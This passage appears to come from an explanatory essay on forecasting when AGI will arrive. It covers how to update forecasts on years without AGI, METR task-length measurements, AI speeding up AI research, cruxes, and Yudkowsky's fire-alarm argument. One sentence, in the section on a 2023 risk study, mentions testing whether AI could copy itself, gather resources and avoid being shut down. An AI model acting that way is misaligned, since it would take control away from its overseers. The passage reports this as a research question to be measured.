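| 2000 | 19% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 12% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 3.7% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

*Chance of AGI by 2036, as Davidson calculated it in 2021.*

The choice among plausible start dates matters a lot to an optimist and hardly at all to a pessimist, because 64 failures in a row would surprise someone who expected quick success but not someone who expected to wait for centuries. The bottom row is weaker evidence against AGI than it looks, because it treats a year in the Bronze Age as an attempt equal to a year in the 1990s. When Davidson weighted each year by the technological progress made in it, the seven millennia before 1956 counted as only 139 attempts, and the figure for a first-year chance of 1 in 300 rose from 0.22% to about 3%.

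He found that the long record of failure is, by itself, only weak evidence for a low chance of AGI by 2036. Anyone who put that chance much below 5% had to be relying mainly on a belief, from before the field began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. The choice of what to count as an attempt matters more than a few extra failures. If each attempt is a fixed percentage growth in the computing power used for AI, a great many attempts fit into a few years of rapid growth, and the central estimate rises from 4% to 15%. Weighing these approaches together, with some allowance for AGI being impossible, he arrived at about 8%, and thought other reasonable choices could give anything from 1% to 18%.

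A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong explainer of the model, called the method useless, objecting that a "first trial" for AGI is a meaningless idea and can't be given a probability. Treating each year of research as a roll of a die is certainly odd. Davidson had anticipated some of this. He argued that you can drop the trials and treat the model as a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will take. He also tried models in which researchers have to finish several steps in sequence. After a few decades, the yearly chances of success in those models were within a factor of two of those in his original model.

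The more serious limitation, which Davidson chose deliberately, is that his model ignores what AI systems can do. It estimates what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard only how much effort was going into AI and that AGI hadn't arrived. In 2021 he warned that this made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems of the day were nowhere near AGI. It probably makes them too low now. The model is still useful for measuring how much the passing of time without AGI should by itself change our estimate, which is very little. Counting the six years from 2021 to 2026 as failures lowers the central estimate of the yearly chance of AGI from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370.

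### Narrow forecasts and broad ones

Forecasters rarely assume a constant rate, and instead give some years more probability than others. The update from not seeing AGI is still simple, because the probability a forecast gave to AGI not arriving by a given date is 1 minus the probability it gave to AGI arriving by then.

A narrow forecast might give AGI a one-third chance of arriving in each of 2027, 2028 and 2029, and no chance in any later year. Someone who starts out undecided between this forecast and Far would give it a 40% chance of being right after a quiet 2027, 26% after a quiet 2028, and zero after a quiet 2029. Someone who keeps believing the narrow forecast would raise their chance of AGI in the coming year from a third to a half to certainty, even as each quiet year gives everyone else more reason to doubt it.

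In February 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a fairly narrow forecast that is easier to refute than most. He wrote that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030". If "almost certainly" means 95%, and 2030 ends without such AI, that outcome will count 20 to 1 against his forecast relative to that of someone who had ruled out such AI by then.

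In *Broad Timelines*, an early 2026 essay for Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord quotes Amodei and argues that hardly anyone should be this sure. Because experts who know the field well still disagree, he thinks people should spread their probability over all the years those experts take seriously. His own median for transformative AI is 2038. He loosely defines this as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and is already doubling the rate of scientific progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100, with a 10% chance at each end, and he puts about a 1 in 5 chance on the next five years. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, that would therefore count only 1.25 to 1 against his forecast, and its absence until 2038 would count only 2 to 1.

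Ord's main example of a broad distribution is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, the best-known advocate of short timelines. Kokotajlo was forecasting when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord reports that the forecast peaked in 2028 but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker concluding from the graph that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, and he thinks this is a pretty good summary of his own view as well as Kokotajlo's.

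Kokotajlo's forecast gave 28% to the current American presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later. If the current term ends in January 2029 without such an AI, and nothing else has changed his mind, the remaining 72% must be scaled up to 100%. The next term then gets 49%, which puts his new median just after that term ends, early in 2033. His median was four years away when Ord wrote, and after three years without such an AI it would be four years away again. His forecast therefore behaves almost exactly like that of the person with the die, although he never assumed a constant rate.

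Something similar has already happened to Kokotajlo. The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, published its members' past estimates in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* in January 2026. In December 2022, Kokotajlo's median was 2027, between four and five years away. In January 2026, it was the end of 2030, about five years away. A critic could say that his date keeps receding, but Kokotajlo published his dates as he went and gave reasons for changing them, such as an argument about the gap between doing well on benchmarks and doing the job. The median of a broad distribution would also have moved later in roughly this way as years passed without AGI.

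Ord worries that the public won't see it this way. Most people treat a named year as the point after which they can complain that the event hasn't happened, and many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction when its authors meant it as an illustration. If 2027 had ended without AGI while Kokotajlo still held the distribution that Ord described, news outlets would have declared him wrong, even though he had thought that outcome at least 72% likely.

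Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved earlier, so a year without AGI would now count more against it. In April 2026, he and his colleagues brought their medians for expert-level AI forward by about a year and a half. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog after its August update quoted his median as November 2028, with a 23% chance by the end of 2027. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, put the chance of expert-level AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, depending on the forecaster (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They also expected an AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. They changed their forecasts mostly because of an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

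On the August figure, a 2027 without AGI would count 1.3 to 1 against Kokotajlo, relative to someone who thought AGI practically impossible that year. On the November figures, it would count between 1.5 to 1 and 2.9 to 1 against the members of the group. Even 2.9 to 1 would not be a refutation, but it would be a larger setback than Kokotajlo had risked before.

However, since August these forecasts have carried a condition, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes as things going as fast as is technically feasible. The November version assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is a sensible way to forecast a technology that governments might restrict, but a quiet 2027 would be no evidence against the group if companies or governments had chosen to slow down. Lifland and colleagues urge such a slowdown, starting with an industry-wide pause and followed by an international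 agreement. If people follow their advice, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right. If AI companies slow down only a little, for mixed reasons, both sides will probably argue over whether the condition held.

### The dates have mostly moved closer

Most forecasts of AGI have moved much earlier since 2020, though a few of those then moved back. Taken alone, the years that passed without AGI should have moved them gradually later.

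| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

*Median dates for AGI, from the AI Futures Project's record.*

The early entries are rough. Kokotajlo's 2050, for example, is reconstructed from a 40% chance he had given for 2040. But the general movement is too large for that to matter. Over four years, Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, moved his median 29 years earlier, and then over nine months he moved it four years later. In 2021 he deliberately discounted short timelines because he thought people drawn to AI safety were more likely to hold them. He began to change his mind after he and the crowd on a forecasting site badly underestimated how fast models would improve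 on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

Forecasts from people outside this small group have also moved earlier. On Metaculus, a site that combines forecasts from anyone who enters them, the average forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. Sarma and colleagues found the same trend in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median forecast moved 13 years earlier for high-level machine intelligence and 48 years earlier for full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues treat the agreement between methods as a reason to trust the signal, but it is a weaker reason than it looks because survey respondents, forecasters and modellers were all reacting to the same few years of language models.

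People with long timelines have shortened them too. In *Updating my AI timelines*, a forecaster who had offered to bet against people with short timelines, and whom others had come to see as "a long AI timelines guy", announced within the year that his views had changed substantially. Ege Erdil, whose arguments against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came up earlier, is a leading voice for long timelines, with a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Even his forecast has moved earlier since 2023.

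In an April 2025 essay, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner recalled that before ChatGPT, "short timelines" meant a real chance of extremely advanced AI within ten or twenty years. People with "long timelines" replied that there was no evidence of it coming in, say, the next thirty years, so preparing would be a waste of time. Now many people who call their timelines long expect human-level AI in ten or twenty years, the range that used to count as short. A sceptic who has kept the label "long" throughout may have changed their forecast by decades without anyone noticing, perhaps even the sceptic.

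One reader of the forum post thought Toner was describing only the tech circles she knew. Two months earlier, someone had asked a room of leading computational physicists whether AI might soon replace them. They laughed, and one answered "not in our lifetimes". The reader conceded that the physicists might not know the latest AI, but said that people in AI might not know how hard physics is. The comment is a fair warning against treating a shift in forecasts as a fact about the world, since a whole community can shift together and be wrong.

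So far, though, the community has mostly erred by underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts made over the previous eighteen months and found that the public and superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, as did Todd by his own account. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly.

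Some forecasters had expected more progress than they got. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought there were good arguments for very fast progress in 2025. By August, that might have meant AI succeeding about half the time on programming tasks that take a person eight hours. This hadn't happened. The length of task that AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 185 days the year before, so progress was faster than usual but not dramatically so. Because he had said in advance what might happen in that period, a few months without it provided some evidence.

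Someone who gave Near and Far even odds at the end of 2020, and has since learned only that AGI hadn't arrived, would now put Near at 23%. (People who think AGI has already arrived will dispute the premise.) The other evidence from those six years would have to favour Near by about 3.4 to 1 to bring that person back to even odds. Kokotajlo, Lifland, the surveyed researchers and the Metaculus crowd all ended up expecting AGI sooner than they had in 2020 or 2021.

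## Can progress short of AGI test the claim?

The passing of years has pushed AGI forecasts later, but the performance of AI systems has pushed them earlier by much more. How much should a new ability in today's AI count as evidence about AGI, which doesn't exist yet?

A *leading indicator* of AGI is something people can observe before AGI arrives and that is more probable if AGI is near than if it isn't. People often forget the second condition. Suppose a new model passes the exam for surgeons. If someone who expects AGI by 2030 and someone who expects it in 2060 both expected this about now, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result shouldn't change anyone's mind, however impressive it is.

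Suppose the first person had also given a 60% chance that an AI would be running a shop profitably without help by the end of 2027, and the second had given 15%. If it happens, the odds shift by a factor of 4 towards the first person's view, and if it doesn't, by a factor of about 2 towards the second's. The shop is a better indicator than the exam, even though the exam sounds harder.

### The turn in opinion between October 2025 and July 2026

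AI agents are systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own. In October 2025 the programmer and AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called them "slop" and thought it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later he tried some new coding agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an 80,000 Hours Podcast episode recorded in July 2026, Rob Wiblin admits that the same reversal surprised him. He had just finished researching a video on why experts' timelines were getting longer when those timelines started getting shorter.

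Pessimists in October had specific reasons for their view. GPT-5 had disappointed the public, although it was exactly on the existing trend. Guests in a series of influential interviews argued that AI couldn't do significant jobs until it became a hundred times more reliable, could keep learning from experience, or had some other major design change. Then Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and over December tens of thousands of programmers found they could hand it whole projects.

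As far as Wiblin can tell, nobody had made any progress on the supposed blockers. More data and computing power had made mistakes at each step rare enough that long chains of steps usually succeeded. So the causal claim that agents wouldn't be useful without something like continual learning failed within weeks. That removed one argument for long timelines, though a sceptic can still say that AGI needs continual learning even if coding agents don't.

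Wiblin then examined seven pieces of evidence from 2026 and found nearly all of them weaker than they look.

### Task length and test scores

One of the seven is a chart from METR, the evaluator whose estimates moved Kokotajlo and his colleagues in November. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The length at which that chance is 50% is the agent's time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take the professionals two hours. The AI usually finishes several times faster than a person.

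The horizon doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and about every four months after that. By the summer of 2026 the tasks were too short to measure the best models well, and METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published an update with much longer tasks on November 20, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

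In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. By March she already thought this much too conservative, because a new Claude model had reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The year came out near the top of her range, at about a work week, or roughly 40 hours, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime. Her forecast tested her view of the trend but not whether AGI is near, because someone who expects AGI in 2060 could have made the same forecast.

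The chart's main weakness is that it covers the work AI does best. Programming gives quick, automatic feedback, which makes it easy to train on. The professionals are also new to each project, and Wiblin thinks an employee who knew it might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. Reliability is also a problem. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. Running it again helps only with the inconsistent ones.

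Time horizons are also an uneven measure of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates the horizons of 26 AI systems and finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early progress look less impressive, but today's models are well past 30 minutes.

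*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that applies to the latest figure of a work week, the true horizon might be anywhere from about two working days to more than two working weeks.

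Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is broader, combining about 40 benchmarks (standard tests of AI) into one scale. Jaeho Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra topped the index with 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Newer models have since overtaken both. Nobody knows what score would amount to AGI, so the index is much better at showing whether progress has sped up than how far there is to go. Wiblin, who would choose the index if he could watch only one number, says it has risen two to three times faster since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

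Another of Wiblin's seven exhibits was a jump on Anthropic's own version of this index. In the spring of 2026, its Mythos model brought roughly six months' worth of progress in three months. Over the next two months, progress seemed to return to its old pace, even though Anthropic's staff were using Mythos in their research. Wiblin suspected that the jump happened because Mythos was an unusually large model, which would make it a one-time gain of the kind that comes whenever a company trains a new largest model. He said that he had only two data points and that they couldn't settle the matter.

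### AI research done by AI

If AI can do AI research, it can bring AGI closer. Sarma and colleagues call the degree to which this is happening the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains.

Anthropic reported in mid-2026 that Claude wrote 80% of the company's merged code and that each employee was shipping eight times as much code as eighteen months earlier. Wiblin objected that code is only one ingredient of research, and that beyond some point more of it adds little. He was also cautious about a test, judged by AI, in which Mythos suggested a better research direction than Anthropic's staff 64% of the time. Anthropic had picked cases where the staff thought they had gone wrong. Where they thought they had chosen well, AI had the better idea only 20% of the time.

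Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the rise in code implies. If the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only so far. A reader replied to him that if people spend half their time on other things, for example, code output can at most double. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that AI has also sped up the other work or that much of the extra code is of little use.

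Asking staff doesn't settle the question. In its May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey on model use gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at answering such questions. In an earlier METR experiment, which Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

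The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After eleven weeks at Anthropic, about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data, METR staff concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the speedup at 1.9 times on Anthropic's index, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

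*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. AI improves through better software and more computing power. If only software improvement speeds up, it must become more than twice as fast for overall progress to double, and Cotra estimates two to three times. Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally and computing power stays fixed, doubling the pace of software improvement takes 2² = 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 3² = 9 times. Because ideas also get harder to find, she settles on about ten times, as if each researcher did ten days' work in one. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

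This was a larger surprise than anything on Wiblin's list, and it counts against his guess that the Mythos jump was a one-off. But the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fits the points quite well. Even this fit includes a substantial acceleration.

Outsiders can't weigh most of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors, and METR says that much of it had several plausible readings. A doubling also needn't lead to another. Wiblin recalls an AI researcher telling him that work that took a year a decade ago now takes an afternoon, but that better tools had only kept progress roughly constant over that decade. If the supply of chips limits experiments, replacing the whole staff with AI might only double the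 pace of progress, or might raise it twentyfold.

### Revenue, running costs and interest rates

Revenue is good evidence that AI does valuable work, because people rarely spend tens of billions of dollars on something useless. Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $47 billion in May 2026. Its recent growth is a poor basis for extrapolation, though. Wiblin points out that if that growth continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal world economic output in early 2028.

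Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. Anthropic's growing share of that revenue would make the total grow faster even if neither Anthropic nor OpenAI did, since OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year throughout and Anthropic about ten times. Revenue is also a poor measure of generality, since a tool that was excellent at programming and useless for everything else could earn a lot of money.

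The cost of running AI is a less obvious indicator. In January Wiblin argued that more than half of the gains of 2025 came from letting models think for longer, which would eventually make them more expensive than people. He has since mostly withdrawn this argument. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that as METR's tasks got longer, the cost of completing them with AI stayed at around 3% of the cost of using a person. This was one analysis of one benchmark, but it removed a reason to expect progress to stall.

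Long-term interest rates offer a different kind of test, because they depend on what investors expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed it in a 2023 essay, *AGI and the EMH*, and developed it in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to be much richer in fifteen years have less reason to save today, and so do people who expect to be dead. If enough investors thought transformative AI was near, borrowers would have to offer savers more, whether the investors were hopeful or frightened. In the simplest version of the standard model:

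real interest rate = impatience + expected growth in consumption + yearly chance of extinction

If investors expected consumption to grow by 20% a year, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be above 20%, because people also want something extra for waiting. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published their essay, the real rate on thirty-year US government bonds was below 2%, and they concluded that markets weren't expecting transformative AI within thirty years.

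By 2025 the rate was a little above 2.5%. But similar bonds paid almost 4% around 2000, when hardly any investors were thinking about AGI, and most of the rise since 2021 came in 2022, while central banks were fighting inflation. So the test still doesn't show that investors expect transformative AI soon.

How strongly low interest rates count against near-term AGI depends on whether investors would see it coming. If they would see it coming half the time, low rates should cut the odds of near-term AGI by only about half. Unlike most forecasters, investors have money at stake, but those who expect extinction have little to gain from a trade that pays out afterwards.

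### Clean work and messy work

Wiblin thinks the best argument for long timelines is that AI learns quickly where a computer can check the answer, which it can't do in most jobs. A manager has to decide what to pay attention to and may never find out whether a decision was right. He collected experiments in which AI comes progressively closer to running something real.

| Experiment | What the AI had to do | Result by July 2026 |
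|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Well-specified tasks from 44 professions | Graders preferred the human's work to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | About $10,000, against over $60,000 for a good human player |
| AI Village | Real projects, such as raising money and organising events | $2,000 for charity, and 23 people at an event in a park |
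| Café in Stockholm | Run the business, including hiring and permits | Bank balance down from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months |
| Shop in San Francisco | Run the business | Bank balance down from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months |

The GDPval figure depends on AI graders, though a year earlier those graders had preferred the human's work. The café's AI manager once ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. Wiblin still considers the café a partial success because it opens and serves coffee, and he notes that many cafés run by people fail too. He complains that nobody can say whether AI is improving faster at clean work or at messy work, because no measure covers both.

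Mathematics is at the other extreme. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture about distances between points. Wiblin didn't shorten his timeline, because mathematics suits AI's strengths and he was slightly surprised that AI hadn't achieved more. AI solved far more famous problems that autumn, so he would have less reason to be surprised now. But his argument for discounting the result still holds if mathematical skill doesn't carry over to running a café.

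Several measurements since July have tested AI on messy tasks. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

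*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of how long a task AI can complete with data from inside the companies. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as the length OpenAI measured on its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's, and Naam found that the gap was growing. This is the closest thing yet to an answer to Wiblin's question, and it favours the sceptics.

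Wiblin's own timeline shortened by about a year over the first half of 2026. In January he would have been shocked to see AI research fully automated in 2027. By July he could imagine that happening, and he thought 2028 was plausible. He still saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s. He also quotes Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works for the US government. Christiano wrote in March that there were no longer strong quantitative indicators that transformative AI *isn't* coming soon, which is a weaker claim than saying that it is.

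### Why no single result decides

In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. The prediction also assumed that they knew of every large body nearby. Urbain Le Verrier blamed that assumption and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune there. He later tried the same with Mercury, whose orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, and proposed a planet called Vulcan, which nobody ever found. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

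The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because deriving a prediction always takes further assumptions. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions must be wrong, but the failure alone doesn't show which. The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further in 1951 and argued that people can keep any belief if they are willing to change enough of the others. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

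Evidence about AGI depends on many such assumptions, above all that a benchmark measures general ability. When scores rise, a sceptic can say that the model saw the questions in training, and this is sometimes right. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 could guess missing answer options on a well-known knowledge test 57% of the time, which suggests that it might have seen the test before. An enthusiast can also explain away disappointing scores. Some recent models earned less in the vending-machine simulation because their developers had trained them to be more ethical, and ruthless tactics earn more there.

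METR found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 when it counted only Anthropic's models, but by 1.4 when it included models from every developer. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two possible explanations. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models are less finely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. These explanations have opposite implications, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which is right.

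Blaming an assumption can be reasonable, as it was when Le Verrier explained Uranus's orbit by proposing an unseen planet. He predicted where the planet would be, so other people could look for it. A sceptic who says that a model memorised a test should likewise predict that it will do much worse on new questions. Someone who blames the café's losses on clumsy software around the model should expect better software to make it profitable. If the excuse leads to no prediction, or the prediction keeps failing, the excuse should be abandoned, as Vulcan was.

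### Stating the cruxes in advance

Excuses are much easier to judge if both sides have said beforehand what would change their minds. A *crux* of a disagreement is a question on which changing your answer would change your conclusion. Sarma and colleagues identify three cruxes in their report, which they say language models mostly drafted under human direction.

The *capability* crux is whether applying more computing power and data to today's kind of AI will be enough to reach AGI. Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so rising scores won't settle the question. The report's test is how models perform after training runs costing $10 billion or more. The case for scaling gets stronger if those models can handle unfamiliar problems, reason about causes and finish long, multi-step tasks, while the case for needing a new design gets stronger if they stay brittle.

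The *diffusion* crux is how quickly AGI would change the economy once it existed. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, yet a study of Danish workers found minimal effects on the labour market through early 2024. Both facts are consistent with either slow economic change or the early years of rapid change. The report concedes that this crux may not be resolvable in small steps, because people who expect rapid change think AGI would overcome obstacles that stop today's AI.

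The *takeoff* crux is how fast AI would improve after reaching human level, and whether outsiders would see it happening. The report recommends tracking how much AI research is done by AI, but cautions that more automation may only keep progress at its present pace. In April 2026 it called for arrangements to give independent evaluators access to the companies' private data. METR got such access a few months later but couldn't publish most of what it saw.

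Wiblin's four cruxes mostly break the first and third of these into narrower questions. He asks how many skills AI needs before it can improve itself unaided, whether some vital ability is hard to teach with current methods, how much training on checkable tasks improves performance on uncheckable ones, and whether a shortage of computing power would hold back automated research. He said that seeing the AI-run shops compete successfully with human managers would change his view a lot.

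A stated crux should come with probabilities, and they must be consistent. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance by 2030 and would raise that to 40% if an AI-run shop made a profit by the end of 2027, which they think is 25% likely. They must then lower their estimate to about 13% if no shop does, because 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 13.3% ≈ 20%.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find cruxes of this kind by having opponents work together, though on the risk of AI catastrophe rather than on timelines. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Half of the 22 participants were worried about AI, all of them specialists, and half were sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The worried group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%.

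For eight weeks the participants discussed their reasons and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and shift their forecasts the most. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The participants estimated that learning the answer would close the gap between the groups by about one percentage point out of twenty. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study.

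The gap shrank when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics then gave 30% and the worried group 40%. The wider definition accounts for some of the change, but the answers suggest that many of the sceptics were more doubtful that such harm would come soon than that it would come at all.

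It may be easier to find cruxes for timelines than for catastrophe, because the intermediate steps are easier to measure. Sarma and colleagues propose that planners should revisit the assumptions behind long timelines once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or does more than half of AI research. If METR's horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will pass four weeks around the middle of 2027. Before then, sceptics and enthusiasts would have to agree whether to count METR's tasks or real projects inside companies, because Naam's figures for the two differ by a factor of more than thirty.

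## Would there be a warning that everyone accepts?

Sceptics and enthusiasts wouldn't need to agree on tests in advance if the evidence eventually became too plain to dispute. Many people who put off preparing for AGI seem to be counting on that, since they say they will act once AGI is clearly close. In a 2017 argument that starts with fire alarms, Eliezer Yudkowsky said the evidence will not become that clear before AGI is running.

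### Why people leave when the alarm rings

Yudkowsky pointed out that a fire alarm is rather poor evidence of a fire. He couldn't recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm when there was a real fire, and smoke coming from under a door is a better sign. But people often sit still in smoke and leave when the alarm rings. He thought this was because the alarm creates *common knowledge*. Everybody hears it and knows that the others have heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for walking out.

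Yudkowsky expected nothing in AI to serve as a warning that everyone accepts before AGI arrives, because AI milestones are ambiguous signs, like smoke. When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess takes less general intelligence than they had supposed. He thought people could argue the same way about every later milestone.

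He also listed the signs that leading AI scientists had said would persuade them AGI was imminent: they could see how to build it with the tools they had, their own work stopped feeling difficult, or an AI impressed them as smart in ways that still seemed magical. He expected the second sign never to appear, because companies pay researchers to do whatever is still hard, and the other two to appear only when AGI had more or less arrived.

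If Yudkowsky is right, "we will act when it is clearly close" doesn't specify a time to act, and people who say it can wait indefinitely. He had seen the same habit among donors to his institute. Those who planned to give "next year" were often still planning to give next year when that year came. He suggested a way to check whether you are waiting for evidence. If you give AGI a 50% chance within some number of years and feel that this is too uncertain to act on, you can imagine that everyone else also gives it 50% and agrees about what to do. If you would then no longer hesitate, your hesitation had little to do with uncertainty about the date.

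This argument would work just as well if AGI were a century away. It does assume that people who ignore today's weak signs will also ignore somewhat stronger ones.

### The smoke experiment

Yudkowsky's evidence about smoke comes from Latane and Darley's *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They asked male students at Columbia University to fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room, then pumped white smoke into the room through a wall vent. They stopped the experiment when somebody reported the smoke, or after six minutes, by which time it was hard to see across the room.

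| Who was in the room | Who reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 students (75%) |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 students (10%) |
| Three students, none of them actors | At least one student in 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

The last row is more striking than it looks, because a group of three has three chances to produce a report. If each student had behaved as the solitary students did, about 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³) would have produced one.

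The students who stayed silent told the researchers they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Latane and Darley's explanation was that each student took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. Yudkowsky put more weight on embarrassment, though the students didn't say they had been afraid of looking silly.

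An earlier experiment by the same two psychologists suggests that embarrassment can't fully explain why people fail to act. People who heard someone having a seizure in another room were slower to help if they believed others could hear it too, even though nobody could see what they did. The reason for inaction matters for AGI because people who have misjudged the danger may change their minds if somebody they respect looks worried, while people who already see the danger and are hiding their concern need permission to act.

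Others have found the basic effect outside the psychology laboratory. A review, *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited*, cites studies of a cinema evacuation in which people who stayed in their seats held others back. But all of these people had seconds or minutes to decide, whereas an argument about AGI goes on for decades and in print.

### What Wright, Rutherford and Fermi really said

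Yudkowsky supported his claim about milestones with three famous historical examples. He argued that if the people who were about to succeed couldn't foresee their success, the rest of us have little chance of doing so. The historical record is less tidy than his account.

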